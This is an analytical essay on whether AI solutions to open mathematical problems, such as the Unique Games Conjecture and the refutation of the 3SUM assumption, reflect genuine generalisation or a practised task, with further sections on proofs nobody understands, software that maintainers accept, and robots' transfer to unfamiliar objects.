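The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains the clearest example of a new idea. In a unique game, many variables each take a value from the same list. Each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value the other must take. If all the constraints can be satisfied, the game is easy to solve, because one can guess the value of one variable and follow the links to the others. Subhash Khot conjectured that when not all the constraints can be satisfied, it is NP-hard to tell whether nearly all of them can be or hardly any. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method.

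Proofs of this kind usually write each possible answer in a highly redundant code and then test it at a few positions. A valid encoding should nearly always pass, and anything else that passes often should resemble a valid one. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, read the proof on the night of its release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which she wrote that it introduces a completely new code and called it "some alien craziness".

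The model's new code let much of the proof rely on an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the methods in OpenAI's release, the code's random disturbances rarely change the result for an honest encoding, but they suppress enough of the irregular behaviour in other encodings for the theorem to apply unchanged. People were also making progress in the same area. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the AI proof rushed to publish their own milestone result.

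A result can also be new because it contradicts what experts believed. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. Many results about how hard other problems are depended on that assumption. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, dated 5 October 2026, with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. They simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training data would have concluded that such a method was impossible.

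Other proofs depend more on combining known methods. A month before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version. The full hypothesis says that certain points all lie on the centre line of a strip, and the weaker result shows that none lie in the outer quarter. Leech and colleagues rate the proof's originality as low because its main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible. Yet those methods produced an unexpected result. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined anyone proving it without also proving the full hypothesis.

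Some of the solutions connect distant areas of mathematics. A favourite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's model had used the trick in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick was already in the literature, so the new step was recognising that it would help with these problems.

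The Komlós conjecture shows how a model can rely too heavily on existing methods. The conjecture says that, given any list of vectors (arrows) of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, one can reverse some of them so that every coordinate of their sum stays within a fixed limit, however many vectors there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes the first proof, by an AI research agent called Odin, as technical and reliant on advanced tools to reach a limit of about 7.5. Most of those tools turned out to be unnecessary if one did not need the smallest possible limit, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof. People's first proofs are often clumsy too, so this is only weak evidence of a difference between people and AI.

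Recent records for elliptic curves required much less invention than the code in the Unique Games proof. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how rich it is in solutions that are fractions. Quanta Magazine reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so finding the new curves was more like solving a larger instance of a familiar problem. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

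It can also be hard to tell whose ideas a proof contains. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026), which concerns the limits of quantum computers, describes a harness in which copies of an Anthropic model looked for existing ideas, proposed new ones, and combined and tested them. Turturean chose the problem and built the harness, and the models produced the mathematics. The division of work is less clear in other collaborations. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved questions, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. Epoch AI refused to count one solution because an author said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning.

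### Strong generalisation or a practised task?

On one reading, these results are strong generalisation. The model had no solution to copy, experts had failed for decades, and the problems came from most areas of mathematics. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, objects to critics who explain such achievements away or move the threshold each time a system crosses it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that even his most sceptical colleagues would once have treated an AI solution to a major mathematical problem as a reason for alarm.

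On the other reading, a new theorem is a new case of a task that models have practised intensively. Developers train models heavily on mathematics, where checking is easy because a program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. The problem is also an exact statement to prove or refute, so it is clear what would count as success. By contrast, a new employee has to find out what the job is, and a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games has to discover the goal.

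This second reading can be tested. If practice and easy checking explain the results, AI should do much worse where it has little literature to read or no reliable way to check its work. But calling a theorem "a new case" obscures how much the generalisation required can vary between problems of the same kind. A new photograph poses almost no generalisation difficulty, in Chollet's sense, for a trained cat classifier, but much of the solution to the Unique Games Conjecture, including the code at its centre, was missing from everything people had written.

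OpenAI could help to separate the two readings by publishing all 4,000 problems with the outcome of each attempt. Researchers could then compare success rates between fields with large and small literatures, using problems that human experts had judged equally hard. Much lower rates in fields with small literatures would favour the practised-task reading, while similar rates would favour strong generalisation. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected problems or how often it failed. The total of 4,000 partly addresses his complaint, but it does not show which fields the failures were in.

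A developer could test this more directly by removing a method from the training data and checking whether the model reinvents it. For example, the developer could train one model without any paper that mentions Sauer's trick and another with those papers, then give both the same two problems. If only the second model succeeded, the achievement would be recognising where a known tool applies. If both succeeded, the model could also devise the tool. Hassabis's 1911 test applies the same idea to a whole theory. Such experiments are expensive because they require training a large model again, and the training data might still include papers that describe the trick in other words.

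Experts could also judge the ideas in proofs without knowing whether an AI or a person produced them. Someone would first have to rewrite all the proofs in one style, because OpenAI's papers are often easy to recognise. Specialists would then mark the steps that had no precedent. If the AI proofs had as many such steps as human proofs of similar importance, it would be hard to argue that models only recombine existing ideas while people invent new ones.

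The existing evidence rules out the more dismissive version of the second reading, in which models only repeat familiar arguments with small changes, because the Unique Games code and the refutation of the 3SUM assumption went beyond that. The evidence does not show that the same systems could handle tasks with an unclear goal and no quick check, such as posing a good conjecture in mathematics. The "invention gap" that ARC Prize wants to test begins with such tasks.

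### Is a proof useful if nobody understands it?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that AI companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

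Solved problems used to work well as a proxy because a person who solved a hard problem usually had to understand it first and could then teach others. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis writes that he considers the real innovation in his most original paper to be its new language, especially two definitions, rather than the theorem that the language made possible. He never published the paper in a journal, but other mathematicians adopted the language, which ended up in a 700-page book. A yes-or-no record of solved problems would leave out this kind of contribution.

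AI can solve an open problem without people understanding the solution. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra for two basic properties of the new code, and it pieced them together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

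The medallists' objection has good replies, which weaken it but don't remove it. One is that understanding can come after the proof. People simplified the Komlós and 3SUM proofs, and knowing that a proof exists makes it much more attractive to look for a better one. But simplifying those proofs took specialists, and there are few specialists for each of the 372 problems. Nicholas Williams, who also wrote for Proofs and Prompts, expects mathematicians to need a lot of time to digest the papers, and agrees that human understanding must always be the aim.

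A proof is also of some use before anyone understands it. Mathematicians often prove results that depend on an unproven conjecture, and a proof of the conjecture makes all of them certain. The Unique Games proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation unless every problem in a much larger class also has a fast solution. This gives anyone looking for such a method strong reason to stop.

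In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) compared an August batch of OpenAI results with earlier successes on the many small problems posed by Paul Erdős. Yuen found the earlier results impressive, but the new ones answered questions Yuen cared about deeply, including one that had taken up a couple of years of graduate school. The results are plainly useful to researchers who want to know the answers, but they use up a shared resource for those who value open problems as a way to train young mathematicians and measure their progress, which is part of Wilton's complaint.

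Outside mathematics, the benefits are still small. Aaronson said in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, although he had no doubt that some uses would follow once people understood the ideas. The new 3SUM method, for example, is important because it shows that a supposed barrier does not exist, but it may save little or no time in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by less than 2%, and any extra work at each step could easily cancel the saving.

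### Software that people accept and use

Software offers a more practical test of usefulness, because maintainers decide whether to accept a change and users decide whether to install the result. The coding company Cognition launched the benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* on 27 October 2026. It grades a model's change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would merge it into the official version. A change can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable because it is hard to read or duplicates existing code. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models it compared.

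A score on FrontierCode is better evidence of usefulness than of generalisation, because a routine repair may be exactly what the maintainer wants and still closely resemble thousands in the training data. Solutions to open problems are very novel but have little immediate use. A test of both usefulness and generalisation would need changes that maintainers want and that have no close precedent, such as support for a kind of hardware that came out after the model's training ended.

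Even acceptable code does not automatically become a product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so measuring usefulness by the amount of code would greatly overstate it.

The difference does not prove that the models generalise badly, because writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time spent on each release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%. The other 64% takes as long as before, so each release takes about 77% as long and a team can produce 30% more releases. These shares are invented, but they show that slow reviewing, testing and planning could produce the whole gap even if the AI's code were perfect. Poor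 code could also produce the gap, if people spent the saved time correcting it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record how long each stage takes and why teams abandon changes.

Mathematics now has a similar bottleneck, with proofs arriving faster than people can understand them. In both fields, the model does best at the stage with the clearest measure of success.

### Unfamiliar objects

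Physical work lacks most of the advantages that mathematics gives an AI system. A robot cannot read millions of worked examples of how a particular object feels in the hand, each attempt takes real time, and a failed attempt may break something. No program like Lean can check that a robot has tidied a room properly. If practice and easy checking explain much of AI's success in mathematics, robots should have more trouble with unfamiliar tasks.

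Solved open problems have so far counted as useful generalisation. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of 2026, robots that had practised with spatulas got better with forks but did poorly with less similar objects. With forks, the robots did transfer their skill to a useful new task, but the two tasks were much more alike than the two branches of mathematics that Sauer's trick was transferred between.

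The comparison between robots and AI models that do mathematics only partly supports the view that success depends on practice, because the two differ in more than their training. Robots have to cope with imprecise motors and incomplete views, and a small error can make them drop a plate. A fairer comparison would train a robot under the conditions that helped in mathematics, with a realistic simulator in place of Lean and a very large number of varied attempts, and then test it on real objects that nobody had simulated. If it still failed, the amount of practice would be a poor explanation for the difference.
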